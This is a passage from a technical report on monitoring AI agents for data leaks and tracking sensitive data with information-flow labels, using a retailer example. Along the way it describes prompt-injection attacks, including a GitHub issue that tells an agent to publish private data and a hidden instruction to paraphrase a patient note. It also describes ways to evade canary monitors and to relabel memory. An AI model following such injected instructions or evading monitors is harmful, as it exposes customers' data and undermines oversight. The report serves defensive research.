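| Detector | Test cases | Caught | Harmless cases flagged | Delay | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
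| Trajectory Guard | Runs altered by GPT-5 | 91% | About 5% of runs (calculated) | 32 ms | Fast enough to check steps before they run |
| TrajAD | Runs altered by a model | 82% | About 17% of runs (calculated) | Not reported | At intervals during the run |
| Zavrak's XGBoost detector | RAS-Eval's staged attacks | 93% | 7% of runs | Not reported | After the session |
| Zavrak's XGBoost detector | ATBench's research runs | 64% | 27% of runs | Not reported | After the session |
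| Claude Code auto mode | Overeager actions | 83% | 0.4% of commands | Not reported | Before the command runs |

When a detector runs determines whether it can prevent a leak or only help investigate one. Auto mode can block a command before it runs. TrajAD checks the run so far every few steps, and if it finds a fault, the harness stops the agent and returns it to the last good step. This can undo a change inside the agent's own environment, but it can't recall a message that B has already read, so the retailer would need to run the check before every reply.

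Zavrak's detector needs the complete session, so it can only report a leak after the session ends. This is still useful, because a leak through shared memory may recur until somebody finds it. A slow detector can also read the whole session.

### Most alerts would be false

Sessions that leak data are probably rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose the retailer's agent handles 100,000 sessions and 10 of them leak data. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 9 of the leaks and about 1,000 harmless sessions.

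With $r$ as the recall, $f$ as the false-positive rate and $\pi$ as the share of runs that leak, the probability that an alert is real is

$$P(\text{leak}\mid\text{alert})=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}=\frac{9}{9+999.9}\approx 0.9\%$$

If an employee spends five minutes on each alert, the retailer needs about 84 hours of work to find nine leaks. For half the alerts to be real leaks, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one false alert per 11,000 harmless runs.

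This problem is often hard to see in research tests because they contain far more attacks than real traffic does. About 86% of the RAS-Eval sessions in Zavrak's test were attacks, so a detector that flagged every session would have been right most of the time. The false-positive rates from these tests are a better guide to the likely workload.

| Source of the rate | Harmless runs flagged | False alerts in 100,000 runs |
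|---|---|---|
| Example above | 1% | 1,000 |
| Trajectory Guard, altered runs | About 5% | 5,000 |
| Zavrak's XGBoost detector, RAS-Eval | 7.1% | 7,100 |
| Kekatos and colleagues, generic rules | 29.3% | 29,300 |
| Del Rosario, trained detector | 66.7% | 66,700 |

Zavrak cites the last rate from R. F. Del Rosario's *Temporal attack pattern detection in multi-agent AI workflows* (2025), which describes a detector trained on about 35,000 synthetic records. Zavrak doesn't say how many harmless runs produced the rate, which is almost exactly two thirds and could come from a very small sample. It may not be typical of trained detectors.

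The operator can raise the threshold to reduce false alerts, but the detector will then miss more leaks. The operator can also pass flagged runs to a second detector. If the second one also had 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and its errors were independent of the first's, about 8 real alerts and 10 false ones would remain. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a harmless but unusual run that triggers one detector is likely to trigger another. The second detector also can't catch leaks that the first one missed.

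### Canary strings

A canary string is distinctive text that an operator plants where it should stay, so that its appearance anywhere else reveals a leak. Anthropic's staff used one in the Slack thread mentioned earlier.

The retailer could create a fictional customer whose delivery note contains a random code. A monitor would search for the code in replies, tool arguments and new memory entries. If the code turned up in B's session, the operator would know that the agent had crossed a boundary. Using a different code for each store would also show which store had leaked.

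Canaries produce very few false alerts, since no genuine customer has a reason to mention the code. They also work when the sequence of calls is normal. But they detect only leaks that include the planted text, so they miss most small leaks.

Suppose 100 of the retailer's 100,000 notes contain canaries. If the harness shows B one randomly chosen note from another customer, the chance that it contains a canary is only 0.1%. If an attacker copies 1,000 random notes, the chance that at least one contains a canary is about 63%. Canaries are therefore much better at detecting bulk theft than at detecting the accidental disclosure of A's address.

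Real searches aren't random, so the retailer can write a fictional note that is more likely to match B's question, such as one about a missed delivery rather than a broken kettle. But if the agent paraphrases the note and leaves out the code, the monitor won't detect it. An attacker can also evade the monitor by encoding the text or splitting it across requests.

The fictional customer must be separate from genuine accounts. Otherwise the agent might tell a real customer about an order that doesn't exist, or staff might include the fictional purchases in their sales figures.

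### Thirty days of normal behaviour

Guidance from staff at AWS and the SANS Institute recommends collecting at least 30 days of baseline data before tuning detection rules. Help Net Security points out that the highest-risk agents, which operators should monitor first, are already running during those 30 days. Operators therefore need controls that work from the first day, such as denying tool calls by default.

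A baseline can also contain the leak the operator wants to find. The retailer's shared memory store has exposed customers' notes since the agent went into service, so a detector trained on last month's sessions would classify those disclosures as normal. The retailer should test the memory store directly and inspect a sample of the sessions before using them as a baseline.

An attacker might also change the baseline. Zhang and colleagues warn that false performance records can cause a self-adjusting system to make the wrong adjustments. They recommend comparing the events the client sent with those the monitoring system received, and checking whether one customer accounts for an unusual share of events. The same checks would hinder an attacker trying to make a strange sequence look common.

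Even a clean baseline becomes outdated. If the retailer builds one in October, the rise in returns after Christmas may look like an attack. A software update that adds a stock check between `read_order` and `track_parcel` would give every parcel enquiry a transition that is not in the baseline. A new model may also choose different tools for the same job.

In Zavrak's results, both detectors did worse on new tasks. The metadata detector's AUROC fell from 0.898 when the training and test sessions included the same tasks to 0.640 when the test sessions contained only new ones. It had apparently learned which tools belonged to which task, which helped less with unfamiliar work. The content detector's AUROC fell less, from 0.992 to 0.891.

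TrajAD generalized better to new types of task. Liu and colleagues trained one version without any tasks set in a simulated physical environment, then tested it on those tasks. Its F1 score was 83.1%, compared with 83.8% for a version trained on such tasks. Its score for identifying the faulty step fell more, from 52.5% to 38.3%. The test faults belonged to the same three categories as the training faults, so a new kind of fault might be harder to detect.

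The retailer could keep a separate baseline for each kind of request, so that a refund doesn't look strange just because most customers ask about parcels. This would leave fewer examples for each baseline, and a rare kind of request might not have enough. The retailer would also have to replay recent harmless sessions through the detector whenever it changed the model or a tool.

### What a sandbox hides from the monitor

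Stronger isolation can make monitoring harder. Many companies run endpoint detection software, which watches the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. Anthropic found that this software couldn't inspect Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Security teams could see that the machine was running, but not what the agent's code was doing inside it.

Anthropic lets administrators retrieve Cowork event logs after the fact, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. It advises other developers to discuss the problem with customers early.

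The harness's log may not show what a script did. If the agent runs a script that opens 500 files, the harness may record a single `run_code` call, and a sequence detector would receive the same entry for a script that opened one file. To tell the two scripts apart, the operator needs records of file access and network connections from the sandbox. The operator should send these records out of the sandbox immediately so that malicious code can't delete them.

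Conventional security software may also misclassify the behaviour of an agent that it can inspect. The AWS and SANS guidance warns that a programming agent that starts many processes can look like an attack to a system designed around human users, and recommends separate models of normal behaviour for agents.

Privacy rules can restrict monitoring. If the retailer doesn't let its detector read messages, the detector has to rely on metadata. In Zavrak's test, detection from metadata was only modestly better than guessing on new tasks.

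### Responding to an alert

Agents act much faster than people can investigate, so an operator has to decide in advance what the system should do after an alert. The AWS and SANS guidance recommends circuit breakers, which suspend an agent as soon as it crosses a set threshold. It also recommends containing the agent in four places at once:

- revoke its credentials and suspend its sessions;
- block its outgoing network traffic;
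- disable its tools and freeze its current state;
- restrict its access to data and record more detail.

These steps overlap because one alone may not stop a leak. A revoked token may keep working until it expires, so the operator also has to disable the tools that use it. Blocking outgoing traffic won't stop a leak through the chat with B, but suspending the session will.

How much the system does automatically should depend on how much harm a false alert would do. With a 1% false-positive rate, suspending every flagged session would interrupt about 1,000 harmless conversations in 100,000. The retailer could reserve immediate suspension for strong evidence, such as a canary appearing in the wrong session. For an unusual sequence score, it could hold the next reply while another check runs. The guidance similarly recommends human review for high-impact actions, however confident the system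 is.

Preserving evidence conflicts with the usual advice to destroy a sandbox at the end of a session. When an alert arrives, the harness should save the sandbox's files and memory somewhere agents can't reach before deleting the sandbox. Every prompt, tool call and response should already be in storage that nobody can alter, since a compromised agent might otherwise delete evidence of what it did.

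Suspending B's session also leaves whatever the agent has already saved in memory, where a later session could load it. Anthropic expects more operators to check saved content when a session begins. The retailer should quarantine everything the suspended session wrote, then use the record of loaded memory entries to find other sessions that read it.

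## Tracking sensitive data across calls and sessions

A sequence monitor records which tools the agent called but not whose data they returned. Information-flow control adds that information. The harness labels each piece of data, keeps the label attached as the data moves, and blocks any action that would send the data somewhere its label forbids.

### Labels, combinations and checks

Bhattarai and Vu take their version of the method from work published in the 1970s. For the retailer, a label could list who may read an item. The label on A's address would list A and the retailer's staff, and the label on B's delivery date would list B and the staff.

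When the agent combines two items, only people who may read both may read the result. If $\rho(x)$ is the set of permitted readers of item $x$, then text $z$ made from $x$ and $y$ has the label

$$\rho(z)=\rho(x)\cap\rho(y)$$

Before the agent sends $z$ to a set of recipients $D$, the harness checks that $D\subseteq\rho(z)$. A message that uses both A's address and B's delivery date may go only to staff, so the harness won't send it to B. The earlier formal definition of a leak relied on an oracle that can identify the source of every piece of text, and labels are a practical substitute for it.

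Many systems use ranks instead of lists. Bhattarai and Vu give an example with three ranks (untrusted, internal and confidential), in which data may move up but not down. Ranks can keep internal documents off a public website, but they don't separate one customer's data from another's, because A's address and B's address are both ranked confidential.

Labels can also record integrity, meaning how much the agent should trust an item. A confidentiality label keeps A's address from B, while an integrity label can stop text in a stranger's PDF from triggering a refund.

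### A note saved on Monday and retrieved on Thursday

Suppose customer A tells a retailer's agent on Monday about a new address and the neighbour who takes in parcels. On Thursday, customer B asks the agent about a missing parcel. The retailer has forgotten to limit each memory search to the current customer's records, so the agent could retrieve A's details while answering B.

| Step | Item | Who may read it |
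|---|---|---|
| Monday: the agent reads A's record | A's address | A, staff |
| The agent writes a note, and the harness saves the label with it | A's note | A, staff |
| Thursday: the agent reads B's order | B's parcel status | B, staff |
| The harness retrieves A's note by mistake | A's note | A, staff |
| The agent drafts a reply using both | Draft reply | Staff |
| The harness checks the recipient, B | Draft reply | Refused |

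B's session still makes the same tool calls, `read_order`, `track_parcel` and `reply`, which the sequence monitor scored as normal. The harness blocks the reply only because the note still had its label after three days.

A memory store that accepts A's address and later returns it without a label would defeat the check. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same fault in a messaging system, where one tool accepts private data and another returns sent messages as public. *MemLineage* (2026) prevents this by attaching the label to the memory entry.

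Summaries need labels too. The system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) registers each summary or paraphrase as a new record that inherits the restrictions of all its sources. Its checker returns only "safe" or "blocked", because an explanation could reveal something about the protected record. However, agents in the MetaPermit tests completed more tasks when they received a specific reason for a refusal. The retailer could send the full reason to a staff log and give the model only the one-word result.

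### Why labels are hard to track through a language model

In an ordinary program, each instruction specifies its inputs and outputs, so a tracker can follow a value from one variable to the next. A language model reads its whole context and produces text without recording which parts it used.

The harness could search the output for A's exact address, but the model may paraphrase it. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a hidden instruction tells an agent to reword a confidential patient note and include it in a memo. The memo reveals the patient's diagnosis and treatment without copying a sentence from the note.

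Data can also affect a reply without appearing in it. If B asks whether anyone at a certain address takes in parcels for the neighbours, and the agent answers "yes" because of A's note, the answer discloses A's arrangement.

The cautious alternative is to assume that the output depends on everything the model has read. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that this is currently the only assumption a system can make. But restrictions then accumulate until the agent can't send much to anyone, a problem known as label explosion.

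For example, the courier is allowed to receive A's address but not the reason A moved. If the agent reads a note containing both and then books a delivery, the booking inherits both restrictions. The harness then blocks the booking from being sent to the courier, even though it contains only the address.

Labelling smaller items helps to some extent. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes a session containing a harmless preference, a private email and a web page excerpt. A single label for the session would mark all three as secret and untrusted. AgentKernel labels each memory entry separately, so a later session can load the preference without the restrictions on the other two. But if the model reads all three entries before it writes, the system again has to work out which ones affected the output.

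*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that estimate how much an output reveals about each input. These could allow harmless work that would otherwise be blocked, but the operator would have to decide how much disclosure is acceptable, and the estimates could be wrong.

### Labelling tools at a gateway

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, presents SAMOS, which sends every MCP tool call through a gateway. A developer or administrator gives each tool two "high" or "low" labels, one for the confidentiality of the data it reads and one for the places it writes to. The gateway keeps one level for the whole session and updates it after each call, rather than tracking text.

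Ntousakis tested the idea on a known attack against GitHub's MCP server. The user asks the agent to deal with the issues in a public code repository. In one issue, an attacker tells the agent to read the repository owner's other repositories and publish personal information from them. With SAMOS, reading the public issue sets the session to low, and the gateway then blocks the agent's attempt to read a private repository.

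The rule would also block a developer who wants the agent to read a public bug report and fix the bug in private code. Ntousakis suggests running a separate session when the work needs data from both levels. If one tool reads both public and private repositories, the developer has to split it in two or make it report the level of each repository.

SAMOS wouldn't separate A from B, because the order tool reads high-confidentiality data for both. A new session starts at low confidentiality unless the user specifies otherwise, so the gateway would treat A's saved note as confidential only if somebody had labelled the memory tool high-confidentiality. The thesis reports no leakage rate, benchmark or overhead. The main advantage of SAMOS is simplicity, since the gateway doesn't need to track individual records or change how the agent plans.

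### Hiding data that the model doesn't need

RTBAS, the earlier system by Zhong and colleagues, reduces label explosion by hiding irrelevant data from the model. The harness divides the conversation into labelled regions, and before each step a screener picks the regions relevant to that step. The screener can be a second language model or a small neural network that uses attention scores, which measure how strongly each part of the text affects the output.

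The harness combines the labels of the selected regions and hides any region with restrictions that the combined label doesn't include. The model then writes its tool call from what remains. If the combined label breaks the tool's policy, the harness asks the user to confirm the call.

In the courier example, the screener could select A's address and hide the reason for the move if they are in separate regions. The booking fails if the screener wrongly hides the address, and the harness prompts for confirmation if it wrongly includes the reason. Neither mistake sends the reason to the courier without permission, because the harness enforces the labels regardless of what the screener selects.

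Zhong and colleagues tested RTBAS with GPT-4o on 629 AgentDojo attack cases, and RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. In one test case, it didn't track a possible injection because the researchers had labelled the user's own text as trustworthy.

Without attacks, task completion fell by 10% with the language-model screener and 7.4% with the attention screener. The drop was largest on the Slack tasks, where the agent completed only 22% and 33%, respectively, because many of them required it to act on untrusted websites. The test skipped suspicious calls instead of asking a user, who might have allowed the agent to complete some of these tasks.

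A separate test covered accidental disclosure in 37 payment, flight-booking and shopping tasks. With the language-model screener, RTBAS asked for unnecessary confirmation in three tasks and failed to ask when it should have in four. Asking before every call would have led to unnecessary confirmations in 11 tasks. The paper appears to swap its written definitions of the two error rates, so the counts here are labelled according to the pattern of its results. When RTBAS misses a confirmation, it has usually withheld data the task needed rather than leaked it.

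### Keeping private values outside the model

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system for personal assistants that assumes the model, its provider and even the user's prompt may be compromised. GAAP stores private values in a database that the model can't read. The model receives only their names, such as "date of birth", and writes a program that uses them.

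For example, the user might ask the agent to check in for a flight. The model writes a program that fetches the passport number from the database and sends it to the airline. Since this is ordinary code, GAAP can trace where the number goes. Before the program first sends the number to the airline, GAAP asks the user for permission and saves the answer.

To track data across tasks, GAAP keeps a log of everything it has disclosed. If the agent later fetches a booking confirmation from the airline, GAAP labels the confirmation as possibly containing the passport number. It also labels data in files, so if one task saves a social security number in a file, the data is labelled when a later task reads it. The retailer could adapt this by treating each saved note like a file, although GAAP is designed to manage permissions for an individual user.

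GAAP also needs descriptions of outside services. Without them, it has to treat anything a service returns as possibly containing any data the user has ever sent it, including a password. A good description also makes permission requests easier to judge, because GAAP can ask whether to send `feedback.txt` to one email address instead of whether to share every file with everyone the email service can reach.

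Stanley and colleagues tested GAAP with GPT-5 on 20 tasks and three types of prompt injection, and no attack succeeded. Without protection, an attack that added the user's social security number to every tool call succeeded in 75% of tasks. A second model acting as a judge reduced this to 15%, and Conseca, the policy-writing system mentioned earlier, reduced it to zero. Neither stopped an attack that replaced the user's phone number with the social security number, though that attack was possible in only two tasks. GAAP's result is more convincing than results from such a small test usually are, because its protection works even if the model doesn't recognise an attack, provided the code analysis and the service descriptions are correct.

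The user received 39 questions from GAAP during the 20 tasks, about two per task, compared with 58 when GAAP cleared its permissions after each task. Even the lower number could cause the approval fatigue that Anthropic saw in Claude Code. GAAP also gives no guarantee for private data that the user types into the prompt. This is a serious gap for a support agent, because customers often type their addresses into the chat.

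### Tracing a leak after the session

NeuroTaint, the system by Cai and colleagues, audits an agent's log after a run, so it can't stop the first leak. It can show the operator how the data travelled.

In one of NeuroTaint's test cases, an agent saves a confidential financial forecast in memory, and three days later another session retrieves it and includes it in a report. NeuroTaint saves a label with the forecast and restores the label when the later session loads the forecast. It then checks the report for exact copies of the forecast, followed by overlapping text and similar meaning. If it finds no match, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have taken the same action if the forecast had been replaced with neutral text.

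The researchers built TaintBench, a benchmark of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Data from the source reaches or influences the final action in 200 of the scenarios. NeuroTaint detected 187 of these 200 and raised false alarms on 16 of the other 200. FIDES, which labels the agent's whole context, detected 108 and raised 106 false alarms.

The difference was largest in the 30 cases that crossed sessions or agents, where NeuroTaint detected 28 and FIDES detected 5. The comparison doesn't suit FIDES particularly well, because it is designed to block forbidden calls during a session. But the results show how much a system misses if its labels disappear when the session ends.

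NeuroTaint's false alarms would be a greater concern for the retailer. It flagged all 14 harmless scenarios in which the output covered the same topic as the source or drew on several sources, but only one of 140 ordinary harmless scenarios. A's note and a proper reply to B are usually both about parcels, so the retailer's false-positive rate could be far higher than the overall 8%. The researchers also used a stricter similarity threshold for what they call safe-control policies, which would have reduced the false alarms if those policies applied to the harmless test cases.

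A second model could help review the alerts. Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed all 16 false alarms while keeping 179 of the 187 real detections. However, it had instructions to treat the benchmark's artificial markers as unsafe, a clue it wouldn't have with real customer data.

Most of the missed cases involved repeated paraphrasing or delayed retrieval from memory. *MemLineage* points out that NeuroTaint doesn't protect its labels cryptographically, so an attacker who can write to the memory store unnoticed could relabel an entry.

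The four systems require the operator to trust different things.

| System | What carries the label | What has to be correct | When it acts | Labels kept between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMOS | Each tool, plus the session as a whole | The tools and their labels | Before a tool call | No |
| RTBAS | Regions of the conversation | The data labels and tool policies | Before a tool call | Not covered |
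| GAAP | Private values and logged disclosures | GAAP's code, service descriptions and user permissions | Before data leaves | Yes |
| NeuroTaint | Logged events and saved memories | The log, saved labels and list of tools to watch | After the run | Yes |

### How much useful work tracking blocks

| System | Attacks or data flows caught | Change in completed tasks | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMOS | One GitHub attack | Not measured | Not measured |
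| RTBAS | Every policy-violating attack on AgentDojo | Down 7.4% to 10% without attacks | About twice the time and cost |
| GAAP | Every attack on its own 20 tasks | 81.0% → 76.0% on its own tasks; 80.1% → 64.6% on AgentDojo | 13% more time |
| NeuroTaint | 93.5% of the flows in TaintBench | None during the run, because it audits afterwards | 0.25 seconds per run |

Stricter checks can block much more. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) has the model write a complete plan before any tool runs. It saves the results with their labels, and later plans can refer to descriptions of those results without the planner reading them. AgentDojo resets the agent between tasks, so Girrens and Wang also built a version in which attacks can carry over from one request to the next.

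Attacks succeeded 0% of the time on AgentDojo and 0.2% on the new version. But the agent completed only 29.0% of the AgentDojo tasks when the label checks were enabled, compared with 53.0% when they weren't. On the new version, it completed 35.3% instead of 62.5%. Memory still worked fairly well with the checks on. Later requests retrieved an available earlier result in 89.9% of cases, compared with 95.4% without the checks.

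Most of the loss came from integrity checks, which reject plans that use untrusted data in important actions. For example, they can block an invoice payment because the account number usually comes from the invoice itself. A retailer that only wants to keep customers' data separate could use confidentiality labels alone, and would probably lose fewer tasks.

GAAP uses no integrity labels but still completed only 64.6% of AgentDojo tasks, about 15 percentage points fewer than an unprotected agent. Some of this loss may come from making the model write programs. CaMeL, which also has the model write code and then tracks the data in it, completed the same percentage with one attempt, but 71.0% when it could correct failed programs up to ten times.

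### Does tracking cover combination and inference?

*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) reviews nine kinds of privacy control for agents. It concludes that only information-flow control covers both leakage by combination, where several permitted disclosures together reveal something that none reveals alone, and inference across a session, where somebody works out a fact that the agent never stated. The paper recommends information-flow control to developers who can add only one advanced mechanism.

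The conclusion is persuasive when the agent itself combines the data. A label connects A's saved note to the reply to B, a connection that a policy can't make if it checks each call separately.

The conclusion is weaker when the recipient does the combining. Suppose the agent tells B that five customers on a street received an average refund of 40 dollars, and later that four of them, excluding A, averaged 30. B can calculate that A received 80 dollars:

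$$5\times 40-4\times 30=80$$

Strict labels would block the first average because it includes A's refund, but they would also block every other statistic about customers. If the retailer makes an exception for averages, both answers pass, and the labels don't reveal that B can subtract one from the other. Differential privacy limits what a set of statistics can reveal about any one person, so it suits this problem better. But Lahjouji and Colaco still consider it an open problem to apply such a limit across an agent's whole session.

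Their conclusion is also a judgement about the literature, not an experimental result. They found no benchmark that tests an agent across databases, documents, tools, memory and other agents under a single privacy policy. The benchmarks they reviewed therefore can't show how well information-flow control prevents leaks that cross all of these.

They rate the method as "emerging", meaning it has research results for agents but is less developed than access control, which they rate as mature. The rating doesn't measure how many services use the method, but SAMOS, RTBAS, GAAP and NeuroTaint are all research systems. Their published tests use benchmarks or staged cases, so they can't show how well the systems would work on a retailer's live traffic.

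### Wrong labels and justified exceptions

Someone has to supply the labels, which is fairly easy for structured data, such as an account balance or the sender of an email. It's harder for free text, where one sentence may contain facts with different permitted readers.

Systems also differ in how they treat unlabelled data. RTBAS assumes that unlabelled text is public and trustworthy, so a forgotten label can allow a leak. GAAP assumes that data from an outside service is private unless described otherwise. This default is safer, but it leads to more questions and refusals.

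A wrong label can be worse than a missing one because it makes a leak look legitimate. In the Agno flaw described earlier, the harness could load A's data into B's session. If the harness then labelled everything in the session as B's, A's address would pass every check. The label should therefore come from the database record that holds the address and stay with the address, whichever session loads it.

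Correct labels can also block a disclosure that the retailer should make. Suppose B is the neighbour who takes in A's parcels. The agent may have to tell B whose name is on the parcel, but the label on A's data blocks this. The retailer needs an exception that lets B see A's name for that delivery and nothing else about A.

The model shouldn't create such exceptions, because a hidden instruction could cause it to do so. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that authenticated sources could justify carefully limited exceptions. For the retailer, such a source could be a delivery instruction that A gave while logged in. B can't approve the disclosure, and A may be offline when B asks, so the harness has to record A's permission in advance or refer the question to staff.

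The retailer could begin by labelling each record only with the customer who owns it, since its database already stores that information. The harness could then label orders and addresses without interpreting any text, and give each note the labels of the records it was based on. Staff would still have to write rules for cases such as neighbours and shared households.
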